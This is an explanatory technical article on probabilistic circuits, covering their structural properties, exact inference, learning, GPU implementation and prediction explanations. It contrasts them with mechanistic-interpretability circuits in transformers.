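# Probabilistic circuits and circuit finding in generative models

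## Two kinds of circuit in machine learning

In machine learning, the word "circuit" has two technical meanings. A probabilistic circuit (PC) is a model of a probability distribution built from simple input distributions, weighted sums and products, arranged so that many questions about the distribution can be answered exactly with little computation. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, a circuit is a part of a network that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase. The term "mechanistic circuit" distinguishes this sense from the probabilistic one.

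Both kinds of circuit are computational graphs, which represent a calculation as a directed acyclic graph. Nodes compute values, edges pass them on in one direction, and no path returns to its starting node. The two kinds have little else in common. The builder of a PC fixes the meaning of every node in advance, since each node represents a probability distribution over some of the variables, and the graph's structure determines which questions are easy to answer. Researchers find a mechanistic circuit inside a network that was trained for some other purpose, such as predicting the next word. Training doesn't label the network's parts, so researchers have to run experiments to learn what each part does and whether they have picked out the right ones.

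### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

Suppose we want to model whether it rains on a given morning and whether there is a traffic jam on the main road. A joint distribution assigns a probability to each of the four combinations.

| | Jam | No jam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Dry | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The joint probability of rain and a jam is 0.20. A marginal probability leaves out one variable by summing over its values, so the marginal probability of a jam is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. A conditional probability takes one fact as known and rescales the remaining probabilities. If there is a jam, the probability of rain is 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57, compared with 0.25 without that knowledge. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) argues that all probabilistic reasoning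 essentially consists of repeatedly applying these two operations, marginalising and conditioning.

The operations are simple, but with many variables they require a great deal of computation. *Probabilistic Circuits* (Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck) describes a commuter in Los Angeles whose navigation software holds a joint distribution over the weather, the time of day and whether each street has a jam. The commuter asks for the probability that it rains and Westwood Boulevard has a jam. Computing this directly means summing over every possible joint state of the other streets, and thirty streets have more than a billion joint states. Finding the time of day most likely to bring a jam somewhere on the route is harder still, because it adds a search for a maximum and the condition that at least one street on the route has a jam.

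Choi and colleagues call a model tractable for a class of questions if it can answer any of them exactly in time polynomial in the model's size. A model can therefore be tractable for one class of questions but not another. Their example is the Bayesian network, a graph that records which variables depend directly on which others. It gives the probability of one complete state of the world in time linear in the number of variables. But computing a marginal in an arbitrary Bayesian network is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, a problem with no known efficient method.

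### Generative models

A generative model represents the distribution that a set of data came from. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2024) defines the task as finding parameters $\theta$ that bring the model's distribution $P_\theta$ close to the true one, typically by making the training examples as probable as possible. One can then draw new examples from the model or query it. An ordinary classifier is narrower. As Peharz points out, a network that predicts a label from some features has learned only that conditional distribution, and it offers no sensible way to predict half of the features from the other half.

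Four types of generative model are in wide use for text and images. An autoregressive language model breaks the probability of a text into a product of conditional probabilities and uses one neural network to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion language model learns to restore tokens hidden at random, and it generates text by starting with every token masked and filling them in over several steps. An image diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a short vector, the latent code, from a simple distribution and passes it through a neural network that turns it into a distribution over the data. A second network, the encoder, estimates which codes could have produced a given example.

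These models are very flexible, but most questions about their distributions can't be answered both exactly and efficiently. An autoregressive model easily computes the probability of the next token given the preceding ones. To compute the probability of the first token given the last, it would have to sum over every sequence that could come between them, which is about 3 × 10²³ sequences for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a gap of five. A VAE generally can't compute even the probability of a single complete example exactly, so its training relies on a lower bound. Peharz similarly argues that score-based models, which include image diffusion models, need approximations for marginals and conditionals, and that these approximations can be difficult to check. He thinks the field has neglected exact inference partly because many researchers assume that tractable models must perform worse.

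### From arithmetic circuits to probabilistic circuits

Tractable models are older than any of these. Choi and colleagues trace them to the 1960s and to models such as the hidden Markov model (HMM), a sequence model with a hidden state that changes step by step and emits one symbol per step. The circuit as a general form came later, out of work on Bayesian networks. Darwiche (2013), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, work that later reviews date to 2003, proposed to compile a Bayesian network into a polynomial and to read the answers to queries off its partial derivatives. For the table above the polynomial is

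$$f = 0.20\,RJ + 0.05\,RN + 0.15\,DJ + 0.60\,DN,$$

where R, D, J and N stand for rain, dry, jam and no jam. A letter takes the value 0 if the known facts rule it out and 1 otherwise. If there is a jam, N is 0 and the other letters are 1, so that $f$ = 0.35, the marginal probability of a jam. The derivative of $f$ with respect to R is then 0.20, the joint probability of rain and a jam, and dividing one number by the other gives the conditional probability of 0.57.

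Written out in full, such a polynomial has one term for every state of the world, which is no improvement on the table. The saving comes from factoring it:

$$f = 0.25\,R\,(0.8\,J + 0.2\,N) + 0.75\,D\,(0.2\,J + 0.8\,N).$$

An arithmetic circuit is the graph of a calculation like this one. *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012) defines it as a rooted directed acyclic graph whose leaves are constants or variables and whose other nodes are sums or multiplications. Its size is its number of edges. Each part of the factored formula also has its own meaning. The first bracket is the distribution of jams on rainy days, and the outer sum mixes rainy and dry days in the proportion 1 to 3.

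*Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2012) describes a method that learns a circuit from data, without needing an existing Bayesian network. It scores each candidate circuit by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for size. Larger circuits are penalized because the time needed to answer a marginal or conditional query grows in proportion to the circuit's size.

Other groups developed closely related models under other names, such as Poon and Domingos's sum-product networks in 2011. In 2020 Choi and colleagues proposed "probabilistic circuits" as an umbrella term and showed how to translate these formalisms into a single one. Its nodes are input distributions, weighted sums and products. A few rules about which variables may be combined at each node determine which queries are tractable. The vocabulary caught on at least among specialists. In *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations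 for Probabilistic Inference*, Vergari, Choi and colleagues call circuit representations the "lingua franca" for tractable models.

Peharz notes that, under these rules, some distributions with a compact description as a graphical model need an exponentially large PC, although a large enough PC can represent any distribution. He considers this theoretical argument inconclusive because PCs have in several cases matched or beaten intractable models in practice. A PC's answers are exact only for the distribution it has learned, so they can still be inaccurate if that distribution is far from the true one.

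### The parts of a transformer

Research on mechanistic circuits now deals mainly with transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. The vector then travels through the layers of the network, and each component along the way reads it and adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving aside a rescaling step known as layer normalisation, layer $\ell$ performs two additions:

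$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term is the combined output of several parallel attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vector at every position it can attend to (in an autoregressive model, the current position and those before it). Positions whose keys match the query better get more weight. The head then computes the weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Attention heads thus carry information from one token to another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries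 of the intermediate vector are the layer's neurons.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention heads also use softmax to produce their weights, so the weights of a head add up to one, but unlike the values at the nodes of a PC, they are not probabilities of anything in the data.

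Because components only add to the residual stream, its content at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Any head or MLP layer can therefore pass information directly to any later one. The computational graph of even a small transformer thus has a great many edges, and a mechanistic circuit is a subset of them.

### From vision networks to language models

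The interpretability sense of "circuit" goes back to work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the network InceptionV1 and defined a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between features in adjacent layers. A feature is a neuron, or a combination of neurons within a layer, and they claimed that features typically respond to something meaningful in the image. One of their circuits detects curves. Its neurons receive positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. Another circuit recognises dogs' heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way.

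The evidence for the curve detectors was unusually thorough. Among other checks, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it worked, and found that it behaved much like the original. They stressed that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. They also claimed that similar circuits form in different networks, but acknowledged that their evidence for this was only anecdotal.

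They also found that one neuron can have several unrelated meanings, which makes its weights hard to interpret and is still a problem for the field. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars from windows above and wheels below, but the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), from the same series of articles, compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions.

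Researchers then applied the approach to language models. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, in which two attention heads together pick up patterns from the input text. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for identifying indirect objects. Barez and colleagues list both among the early results. The definition of a circuit also widened. The nodes may now be attention heads, MLP layers or features, and the edges stand for any flow of information between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability across a dataset, while others trace how features combine to produce the answer to a single query.

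Researchers have not settled what the parts should be. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do and testing the descriptions. It reports that the first step is already difficult, because neurons, attention heads and layers do not seem to be natural units. In an online forum thread, *What is a circuit?*, one participant asks whether a circuit is a subgraph or a sequence of operations on features, and a reply describes the circuits found so far as "generally, not crisp". This is informal evidence, but it fits a warning from Barez and colleagues that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing or removing internal values and measuring how the output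 changes, and the result holds only for the inputs and the kind of replacement they chose.

| | Probabilistic circuit | Mechanistic circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Data or an existing probabilistic model to build it from; then a query, with the values of any known variables | A trained network, a behaviour, and examples that bring the behaviour out |
| Output | A probability or another quantity computed from the distribution | A subgraph, with a claim about what it does |
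| Guarantee | Exact answers about the model's own distribution, in polynomial time, for the queries that its structure supports | None about the role of the subgraph |
| Left to test | Whether the distribution fits the data | Whether the subgraph produces the behaviour, whether it is complete, and whether the account of its parts is correct |

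## Building a probabilistic circuit and computing exact answers

A probabilistic circuit has three kinds of node. An input node holds a distribution over one variable, or over a small group of variables. A sum node computes a weighted sum of the nodes that feed into it, using weights that are never negative, and a product node multiplies its inputs together:

$$S(x) = \sum_i \theta_i N_i(x), \qquad P(x) = \prod_i N_i(x).$$

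To find the probability of a complete set of values, one gives each input node the values of its own variables and works upwards to the final node, the root, whose value is the answer. With continuous variables, the same procedure gives a density.

Each node has a scope, the set of variables it depends on. An input node's scope is the set of variables in its distribution, and any other node's scope is the union of its inputs' scopes. The root's scope normally includes all the variables.

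### A circuit with two variables

Let X1 and X2 be variables that are either 0 or 1. The root is a sum node over two product nodes, and each product node multiplies one input node for X1 by one for X2.

| | Weight in the sum | P(X1 = 1) | P(X2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Second product | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The probability that both variables are 1 is

$$p(1,1) = 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.432 + 0.024 = 0.456.$$

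To get the marginal probability that X1 = 1, we don't have to list the values of X2. Its probabilities add up to 1 in either product, so we set both of its input nodes to 1 and run the same calculation again:

$$p(X_1 = 1) = 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.62.$$

Dividing the first result by the second gives the conditional probability that X2 = 1 given X1 = 1, which is 0.456 / 0.62, or about 0.735. The unconditional probability that X2 = 1 is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. These probabilities differ, so the two variables are dependent. The dependence comes from the sum node, since the variables are independent within each product node.

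We can read the sum node as a hidden variable, a switch that picks the first product with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The node adds the two cases because we don't observe the switch. When we observe X1 = 1, the first product accounts for 0.54 of the total of 0.62, so the probability that the switch picked it rises from 0.6 to 0.871. With 0.871 and 0.129 as its new weights, the sum node gives 0.871 × 0.8 + 0.129 × 0.3, which is again 0.735.

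Peharz shows that this reweighting works throughout a larger circuit, provided that the circuit has the two properties described below. After observing $z$, one replaces every weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\frac{\theta_i N_i(z)}{\sum_j \theta_j N_j(z)}$$

and every input distribution by its own conditional distribution. The result is a new circuit with the same structure, which one can query or condition further. The hidden variables also provide a way to draw samples. Starting at the root, one picks a single input of each sum node at random according to the weights, follows all the inputs of each product node, and draws values from the input distributions at the end of each path.

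Means and covariances take one pass as well. In the example, X1 and X2 have no covariance within either product, so all of it comes from the difference between the products:

$$0.6\,(0.9 - 0.62)(0.8 - 0.60) + 0.4\,(0.2 - 0.62)(0.3 - 0.60) = 0.084.$$

### Why a marginal takes one pass

Setting an input node to 1 gives the right marginal only if the circuit has a suitable structure. Smoothness and decomposability are together sufficient. Smoothness means that all inputs of a sum node have the same scope, and decomposability means that the inputs of a product node have disjoint scopes.

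Suppose we want to remove some variables $z$ and keep the others, $y$. For continuous variables this means integrating over their values instead of summing, but the argument is the same. At a sum node, we can move the integral inside the sum:

$$\int \sum_i \theta_i N_i(y,z)\,dz = \sum_i \theta_i \int N_i(y,z)\,dz.$$

At a decomposable product node, each variable occurs in only one factor, and the other factors are constants as far as that variable is concerned. The integral therefore splits:

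$$\iint N(u)\,N'(v)\,du\,dv = \left(\int N(u)\,du\right)\left(\int N'(v)\,dv\right).$$

By repeating these two steps from the root downwards, we push all the integration into the input nodes, where it's easy. A distribution over a single variable integrates to 1, and we can integrate variables out of a multivariate Gaussian by deleting their entries from the mean and the covariance matrix. An ordinary upward pass then gives the exact marginal. The pass uses each edge once, so its running time is linear in the number of edges. With a circuit of 10,000 edges over the commuter's thirty streets, any marginal takes about 10,000 additions and multiplications, rather than a sum over all the streets' joint states.

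*On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (Choi and Darwiche, 2017) gives small examples of what goes wrong without each property. In the first, a product node multiplies a table over A, with entries 1 and 2, by a table over A and B, with entries 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correct products for the four combinations of values are 3, 4, 10 and 12, which sum to 29. But if we sum out both variables by setting every indicator to 1, the circuit gives (1 + 2) × (3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 54. Both tables depend on A, so the circuit wrongly multiplies entries for A = 1 in one table by entries for A = 0 in the other.

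The second example lacks smoothness. Write $a$ and $\bar a$ for the two values of A, and likewise for B, and set these letters to 0 or 1 as in the polynomial for rain and jams. The circuit $ab + \bar a$ gives the value 1 to three of the four combinations and 0 to the remaining one. Two of those three combinations contain $\bar a$, so the total for $\bar a$ should be 2, but the circuit gives 1 because its second term doesn't include B. Multiplying that term by $(b + \bar b)$ fixes the problem. The same method can repair any circuit, in at most quadratic time according to *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022). There is no similarly fast way to make a circuit decomposable, and much of the work of building a circuit goes into achieving decomposability.

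If the weights of every sum node in a smooth and decomposable circuit add up to 1, each node is a probability distribution over its scope. This requirement doesn't restrict what the circuit can represent. Peharz explains that a single bottom-up pass can rescale arbitrary non-negative weights to meet it without changing the circuit's structure or distribution.

### The most probable assignment needs determinism

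Another common question is which combination of values is most probable, for instance which set of streets is most likely to be jammed on Monday at nine. Reusing the same pass but replacing each sum with a maximum, which keeps only the best branch, can give the wrong answer.

Suppose a sum node has three inputs with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first input puts all its probability on (1,1), and the other two put all of theirs on (0,0). Taking the best branch returns (1,1), which has probability 0.4. This misses the more likely answer, (0,0), because its probability of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 is split between two branches.

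Determinism rules this out. A sum node is deterministic if, for any complete set of values, at most one of its inputs is non-zero. The node above violates this at (0,0). If we merge its last two inputs into one with weight 0.6, the node becomes deterministic and the best branch is the right one. In general, when only one term of a sum can be non-zero, the sum equals its largest term, and

$$\max_x \sum_i \theta_i N_i(x) = \max_i \; \theta_i \max_x N_i(x).$$

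The factors of a decomposable product node share no variables, so one can maximise each factor separately and combine the results. A single pass therefore finds the most probable assignment, provided one can maximise the input distributions.

Without determinism, there is probably no fast way to find the most probable assignment. Choi and Darwiche prove that deciding whether any assignment exceeds a given probability in a smooth and decomposable circuit is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Their proof starts from a naive Bayes model, in which several features are independent given a class variable. This model has a small deterministic circuit over the class and the features. Summing out the class leaves a circuit that is still smooth and decomposable, but its branches now overlap because different classes can produce the same features. Finding the most probable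 features in a naive Bayes model was already known to be NP-hard, so the same task is hard for this circuit. According to Choi and Darwiche, Poon and Domingos's 2011 work on sum-product networks mistakenly used the best-branch method on non-deterministic circuits, and later researchers noticed the error.

This result looks paradoxical, because for Bayesian networks computing marginals is harder than finding the most probable assignment. Choi and Darwiche explain that the hard work happens during the circuit's construction. The finished circuit in effect stores the answers to exponentially many marginal queries, but not to maximisation queries. Determinism makes maximisation queries easy too, but some distributions then require an exponentially larger circuit.

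A harder query combines the two operations. Van den Broeck and Choi (2023), in *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits*, ask which combination of roads is most likely to be jammed at nine, whatever the day, so one has to sum over the days and then maximise over the roads. Ordinary determinism isn't enough, because branches that differ only in the day overlap once the day is summed out. Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, use a condition called marginal determinism. It applies to every sum node whose scope includes a variable being maximised, and requires the node's branches to stay distinct when one looks only at those variables. One can then take maxima at these nodes and ordinary sums at the rest.

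With continuous variables, the most probable point can also be a poor summary. Peharz gives the example of a mixture with 99.9% of its probability in a broad peak around −10 and 0.1% in an extremely narrow peak at 9. The density is highest at 9, but values near 9 are very unlikely. The mean, −9.981, is a better guess if small errors matter less than large ones.

### Multiplying circuits with a shared vtree

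Some questions involve two distributions. For example, the probability that independent draws from models $p$ and $q$ coincide is $\sum_x p(x)\,q(x)$. This sum would take one pass to compute if the product $p(x)\,q(x)$ were a smooth and decomposable circuit. Decomposability of the two original circuits doesn't guarantee this, because they may split the variables differently.

Structured decomposability requires every product node to divide its variables in the same way as some node of a vtree, a binary tree fixed in advance with the variables at its leaves. A balanced vtree over four variables might first separate X1 and X2 from X3 and X4, and then split each pair. A right-linear vtree separates one variable at a time from the rest, so it defines an order on the variables.

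Two circuits that follow the same vtree are easy to multiply. A sum times a sum is a sum over all pairs of terms:

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i P_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j b_j Q_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, P_i Q_j.$$

If $P_i = LR$ and $Q_j = L'R'$ split their variables in the same way, their product equals $(LL')(RR')$. The two brackets share no variables, so the new product node is decomposable, and the same step then applies inside each bracket. The resulting circuit is at most about as large as the product of the two original sizes. The method fails if, for example, the first circuit separates X1 and X2 from X3 while the second separates X1 from X2 and X3, because every grouping of the factors leaves at least one variable on both sides.

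Products make more elaborate queries possible. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, although the logarithm in its formula generally requires determinism as well. Another is the effect of an intervention. Suppose the time of day, $z$, influences both roadworks, $x$, and traffic jams, $y$. Under the usual assumptions of causal inference, the probability of a jam if the city starts roadworks is $\sum_z p(z)\,p(y \mid x, z)$, which requires marginals, a division and a product. Wang and Kwiatkowska derived the first polynomial-time algorithms for such queries on probabilistic circuits. With their rules, one can work backwards from a formula to the structural properties that the circuit must have, and impose those properties before training.

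### A hidden Markov model as a circuit

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a useful example because its circuit is simple to write down. Suppose an HMM has two hidden states, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. At each step it emits 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits 0. It then switches states with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in the same state.

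Let $A_t$ be the probability of all symbols from step $t$ onwards if the state at step $t$ is A, and define $B_t$ in the same way. Write $e_A(x_t)$ and $e_B(x_t)$ for the probabilities of emitting the symbol $x_t$ in the two states. Then

$$A_t = e_A(x_t)\,(0.9\,A_{t+1} + 0.1\,B_{t+1}), \qquad B_t = e_B(x_t)\,(0.1\,A_{t+1} + 0.9\,B_{t+1}),$$

and the root is $0.5\,A_1 + 0.5\,B_1$. At the last step, $A_t$ and $B_t$ are just the emission probabilities.

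These formulas are a probabilistic circuit. The emission probabilities are input nodes, each bracket is a sum node weighted by the transition probabilities, and each product of an emission probability and a bracket is a product node. The circuit is smooth because both inputs of a sum cover the same later symbols. It is decomposable because each product separates the current symbol from the later ones, following a right-linear vtree. Both sums reuse the same two nodes from the next step, so the circuit adds eight edges per symbol. For 20 symbols it has about 150 edges, although there are more than a million sequences of hidden states.

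Suppose the first symbol is 1. Reweighting the root as before gives the updated belief about the hidden state:

$$P(A \mid 1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.727.$$

The state may then change before the next symbol, so the belief in A becomes 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1, or about 0.682. The probability that the next symbol is also 1 is 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3, or about 0.641, compared with 0.55 before the first observation. This update repeats after each symbol. If a symbol is missing, its input nodes take the value 1, so only the transition changes the belief.

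This circuit is not deterministic, since both states can emit either symbol. It gives exact marginals for any subset of the symbols, but the best-branch method may fail to find the most probable sequence of symbols. Adding the hidden states as explicit variables makes the circuit deterministic, because a complete assignment then specifies which branch to take. One pass can then find the most probable sequence of hidden states for a given sequence of symbols. This is the Viterbi algorithm. Choi and Darwiche caution that the extended circuit represents a different distribution, so its most probable assignment generally doesn't give the most probable assignment of the original variables.

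### Choosing the structure

If a suitable model already exists, software can compile it into a circuit. For a Bayesian network, Darwiche describes encoding the network as a logical formula with weights, compiling the formula into a decomposable and deterministic logical circuit, and replacing each "and" with a product and each "or" with a sum. Compilation can be slow, but it needs to happen only once, and every later query is fast. Peharz describes a similar conversion for decision trees. Each split becomes a sum node, weighted by the share of training examples that go each way, and each leaf gets a simple distribution over the features. Under certain conditions the circuit makes the same predictions as the tree, and it can also handle examples with missing features.

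Without an existing model, the circuit's structure can be learned from data. The standard method, LearnSPN, builds a circuit from the top down. If it can divide the variables into groups that look independent, it adds a product node with one input per group. Otherwise, it clusters the examples and adds a sum node with one input per cluster. It then repeats the procedure on each part. LearnSPN never revises a decision, so an early mistake affects every part of the circuit below it.

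In *SymCircuit*, Ju (2026) tries to avoid this by training a transformer to write circuits as token sequences. A grammar blocks every token that would violate smoothness or decomposability, and training rewards circuits that give the data a high probability. On NLTCS, a small standard benchmark, the method closed 93% of the gap to LearnSPN but didn't match it, even though the transformer had first learned to imitate LearnSPN's circuits. The larger of the two test datasets has only 69 variables and the results on it are preliminary, so the work gives little reason so far to abandon the greedy method.

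For large problems, researchers often skip the search and use a fixed template. One template splits the variables at random into two halves and splits each half again, down to a chosen depth. Repeating this produces several trees, and a sum node at the root mixes them. For images, Poon and Domingos's template cuts the picture into smaller and smaller rectangles. Templates guarantee the required properties and leave only the weights and input distributions to learn.

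### Fitting the weights

A deterministic circuit is easy to fit because each training example follows a single branch at every sum node it reaches. The best weights are therefore the proportions of examples that take each branch. In other circuits the branch is hidden, and the usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden branches and updating the parameters.

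Suppose the training data for the two-variable circuit consist of one example of (1,1) and one of (0,0). With the current weights, the first product contributes 0.432 of the 0.456 that the circuit assigns to (1,1), a share of 0.947. For (0,0), its share is 0.012 / 0.236, or 0.051. EM averages the two shares and changes the first product's weight from 0.6 to 0.499. It updates the input distributions in the same way, counting each example in proportion to its share. EM then recomputes the shares and repeats the updates, and no full EM step lowers the probability of the training data.

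Peharz, Lang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Einsum Networks* that ordinary deep-learning software can compute these shares, because the share EM needs for each weight is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight, multiplied by the weight. They also used a version of EM that processes a small batch of examples at a time and moves the parameters only part of the way towards the new values. This is faster on large datasets, but it no longer guarantees steady improvement.

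One can also train a circuit by gradient ascent, like any other neural network. Ju combines the two approaches, using a recent batch version of EM called Anemone for the sum weights and Adam, a common gradient method, for the input distributions. Ju reports that Anemone converges eight times faster than Adam on circuit parameters. But applying Anemone to the input distributions made the log-likelihood fall from −5.37 to −25.30 early in training.

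### Running large circuits on modern hardware

Graphics processors are fast at multiplying large, dense matrices, whereas a probabilistic circuit is a sparse graph of many small operations. Peharz recalls that his first attempts treated every node as a separate operation and ran poorly. A later version grouped nodes into vectors, but it was still about 50 times slower than a comparable multi-layer perceptron.

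Einsum networks go further. Each node becomes a vector of K distributions with the same scope but different parameters. A product node combines every entry of one vector $N$ with every entry of another vector $N'$, and a sum node mixes the resulting K² products in K different ways:

$$S_k = \sum_{i,j} W_{kij}\, N_i\, N'_j.$$

Numerical libraries can do this calculation for a whole layer of the circuit in one call to the einsum function. The probability of an entire image is a product of thousands of factors and may be too small for the computer to represent, so the software stores logarithms. To add probabilities, it subtracts the largest logarithm in each vector, which keeps the numbers in a safe range, and then exponentiates. This avoids storing the K² products and takes 2K exponentials per vector node, compared with K³ in earlier implementations.

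In tests on synthetic data with 512 variables, Peharz and colleagues found that einsum networks usually trained ten to a hundred times faster than two earlier systems. They were still about five times slower than a comparable perceptron, a gap Peharz thinks specialised code could close. This speed let the team train circuits on photographs of house numbers and on faces of 128 × 128 pixels, or 49,152 colour values per image. They divided each dataset into 100 clusters, trained one circuit per cluster and mixed the circuits with a sum node. This took five hours for the house numbers and three for the faces on a single processor. Some generated house numbers could pass for real ones. The faces were too smooth and had visible stripes, and the images were worse than those of the leading generative models of the time. But the same circuits could fill in a missing half of a picture, without further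 training, by sampling from the exact conditional distribution.

Later work has tried to make the sum layers more efficient. PyJuice, a software library for probabilistic circuits, groups nodes into blocks that a graphics processor can handle as small dense matrices. Another approach replaces the large weight matrices with Monarch matrices. A Monarch matrix is the product of two matrices whose non-zero entries all lie in blocks along the diagonal, with a fixed reordering of the entries in between. A dense matrix connecting 10,000 nodes to 10,000 others has 100 million weights, while a Monarch matrix with 100 blocks of 100 × 100 in each factor has only 2 million. If the rows of both factors are non-negative and add up to 1, the rows of their product do too, so the replacement amounts to two sparse layers of sum nodes in place of one dense layer. The circuit stays smooth and decomposable, and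 marginals remain exact. An HMM with 10,000 hidden states could use such a matrix for its transitions, but it could not then represent every possible transition table.

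## Explaining a prediction by exact inference

To explain a classifier's prediction, we can hide some of the inputs and check how well the others determine the output. The result depends on which values the hidden inputs might have had, and a probabilistic circuit (PC) that models the inputs can compute the exact distribution of those values given the visible ones. The classifier can be a separate model, such as a decision tree, or part of the same circuit, with the class as one more variable.

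The two-variable circuit with weights 0.6 and 0.4 is enough to show how the main methods work. It assigns probability 0.456 to (1,1), 0.164 to (1,0), 0.144 to (0,1) and 0.236 to (0,0). Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if X1 and X2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. We want to explain its output of 1 at (1,1).

### Expected prediction and same-decision probability

Let $z$ be the visible values and $m$ the hidden ones. The expected prediction is the classifier's average output when the hidden values follow their conditional distribution:

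$$EP(z) = \sum_m P(m \mid z)\, f(z, m).$$

If we know only that X1 = 1, the expected prediction is the conditional probability found earlier, 0.735. If we know only that X2 = 1, it is 0.456 / 0.60 = 0.76. It is 0.456 if we know neither value and 1 if we know both.

The same-decision probability is the chance that the classifier, after seeing the hidden values, would make the same decision as it makes on the full input. In the example it equals the expected prediction, because the classifier only outputs 0 or 1. The two differ for a classifier that outputs a probability and decides by comparing it with a threshold. Suppose the output at (1,1) were 0.55 instead of 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Given X2 = 1, the same-decision probability would still be 0.76, but the expected prediction would drop to 0.418 because the classifier is less sure at (1,1).

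In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) give two reasons for preferring the expected prediction to the same-decision probability. They argue that a doctor cares more about the odds that a patient has cancer than about a yes-or-no decision. The same-decision probability is also NP-hard to compute, even if both the classifier and the input distribution are naive Bayes models.

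The expected prediction is tractable for several combinations of classifier and input distribution. If one PC models both the class $c$ and the inputs, it reduces to an ordinary conditional probability:

$$\sum_m P(m \mid z)\, P(c \mid z, m) = P(c \mid z).$$

To get a decision tree's expected output, we add up the outputs of its leaves, weighting each by the probability of reaching that leaf given the visible values. The PC supplies these probabilities as marginals. A forest of boosted trees adds the outputs of its trees to get the log-odds, $\log(f/(1-f))$, so we can add the trees' expectations to get the expected log-odds. But converting log-odds to a probability is nonlinear, so we have to approximate the forest's expected probability.

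A high expected prediction also guarantees a minimum same-decision probability. Let $T$ be the decision threshold and $U$ an upper bound on the output given $z$. Outputs that lead to the other decision are below $T$, and the rest are at most $U$, so $EP < T(1 - SDP) + U \cdot SDP$. Rearranging gives

$$SDP > \frac{EP - T}{U - T}.$$

With $T$ = 0.5 and $U$ = 1, knowing X2 guarantees a same-decision probability above 0.52, and the true value is 0.76. The bound is loose here because it allows for outputs just under the threshold, whereas this classifier's outputs below the threshold are all 0.

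### Searching for a sufficient explanation

For a positive prediction, Wang and colleagues define a sufficient explanation as a set of at most $k$ input values with the highest expected prediction. If several sets tie, they choose the most probable one. This tie-break also favours smaller sets, since adding a value can never make a set more probable. For $k$ = 1, the explanation in our example is X2 = 1. We can also fix a minimum expected prediction and find the smallest set that reaches it. At a minimum of 0.75, X2 is sufficient on its own but X1 is not. A logical explanation has to guarantee the prediction for every combination of hidden values, so it would need both X1 and X2.

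With many inputs there are too many sets to try, so the method uses beam search. It starts from the empty set. At each step it tries adding each remaining input to each set it has kept, then keeps the $b$ new sets with the highest expected predictions. It stops when the sets have $k$ members. With $n$ inputs this takes at most about $nkb$ expected predictions, or about 118,000 for an image of 784 pixels, a beam of 5 and explanations of 30 pixels. The expected predictions can be exact, but the search is a heuristic. Two inputs that matter only in combination may seem useless on their own, and the beam can drop both before trying them together.

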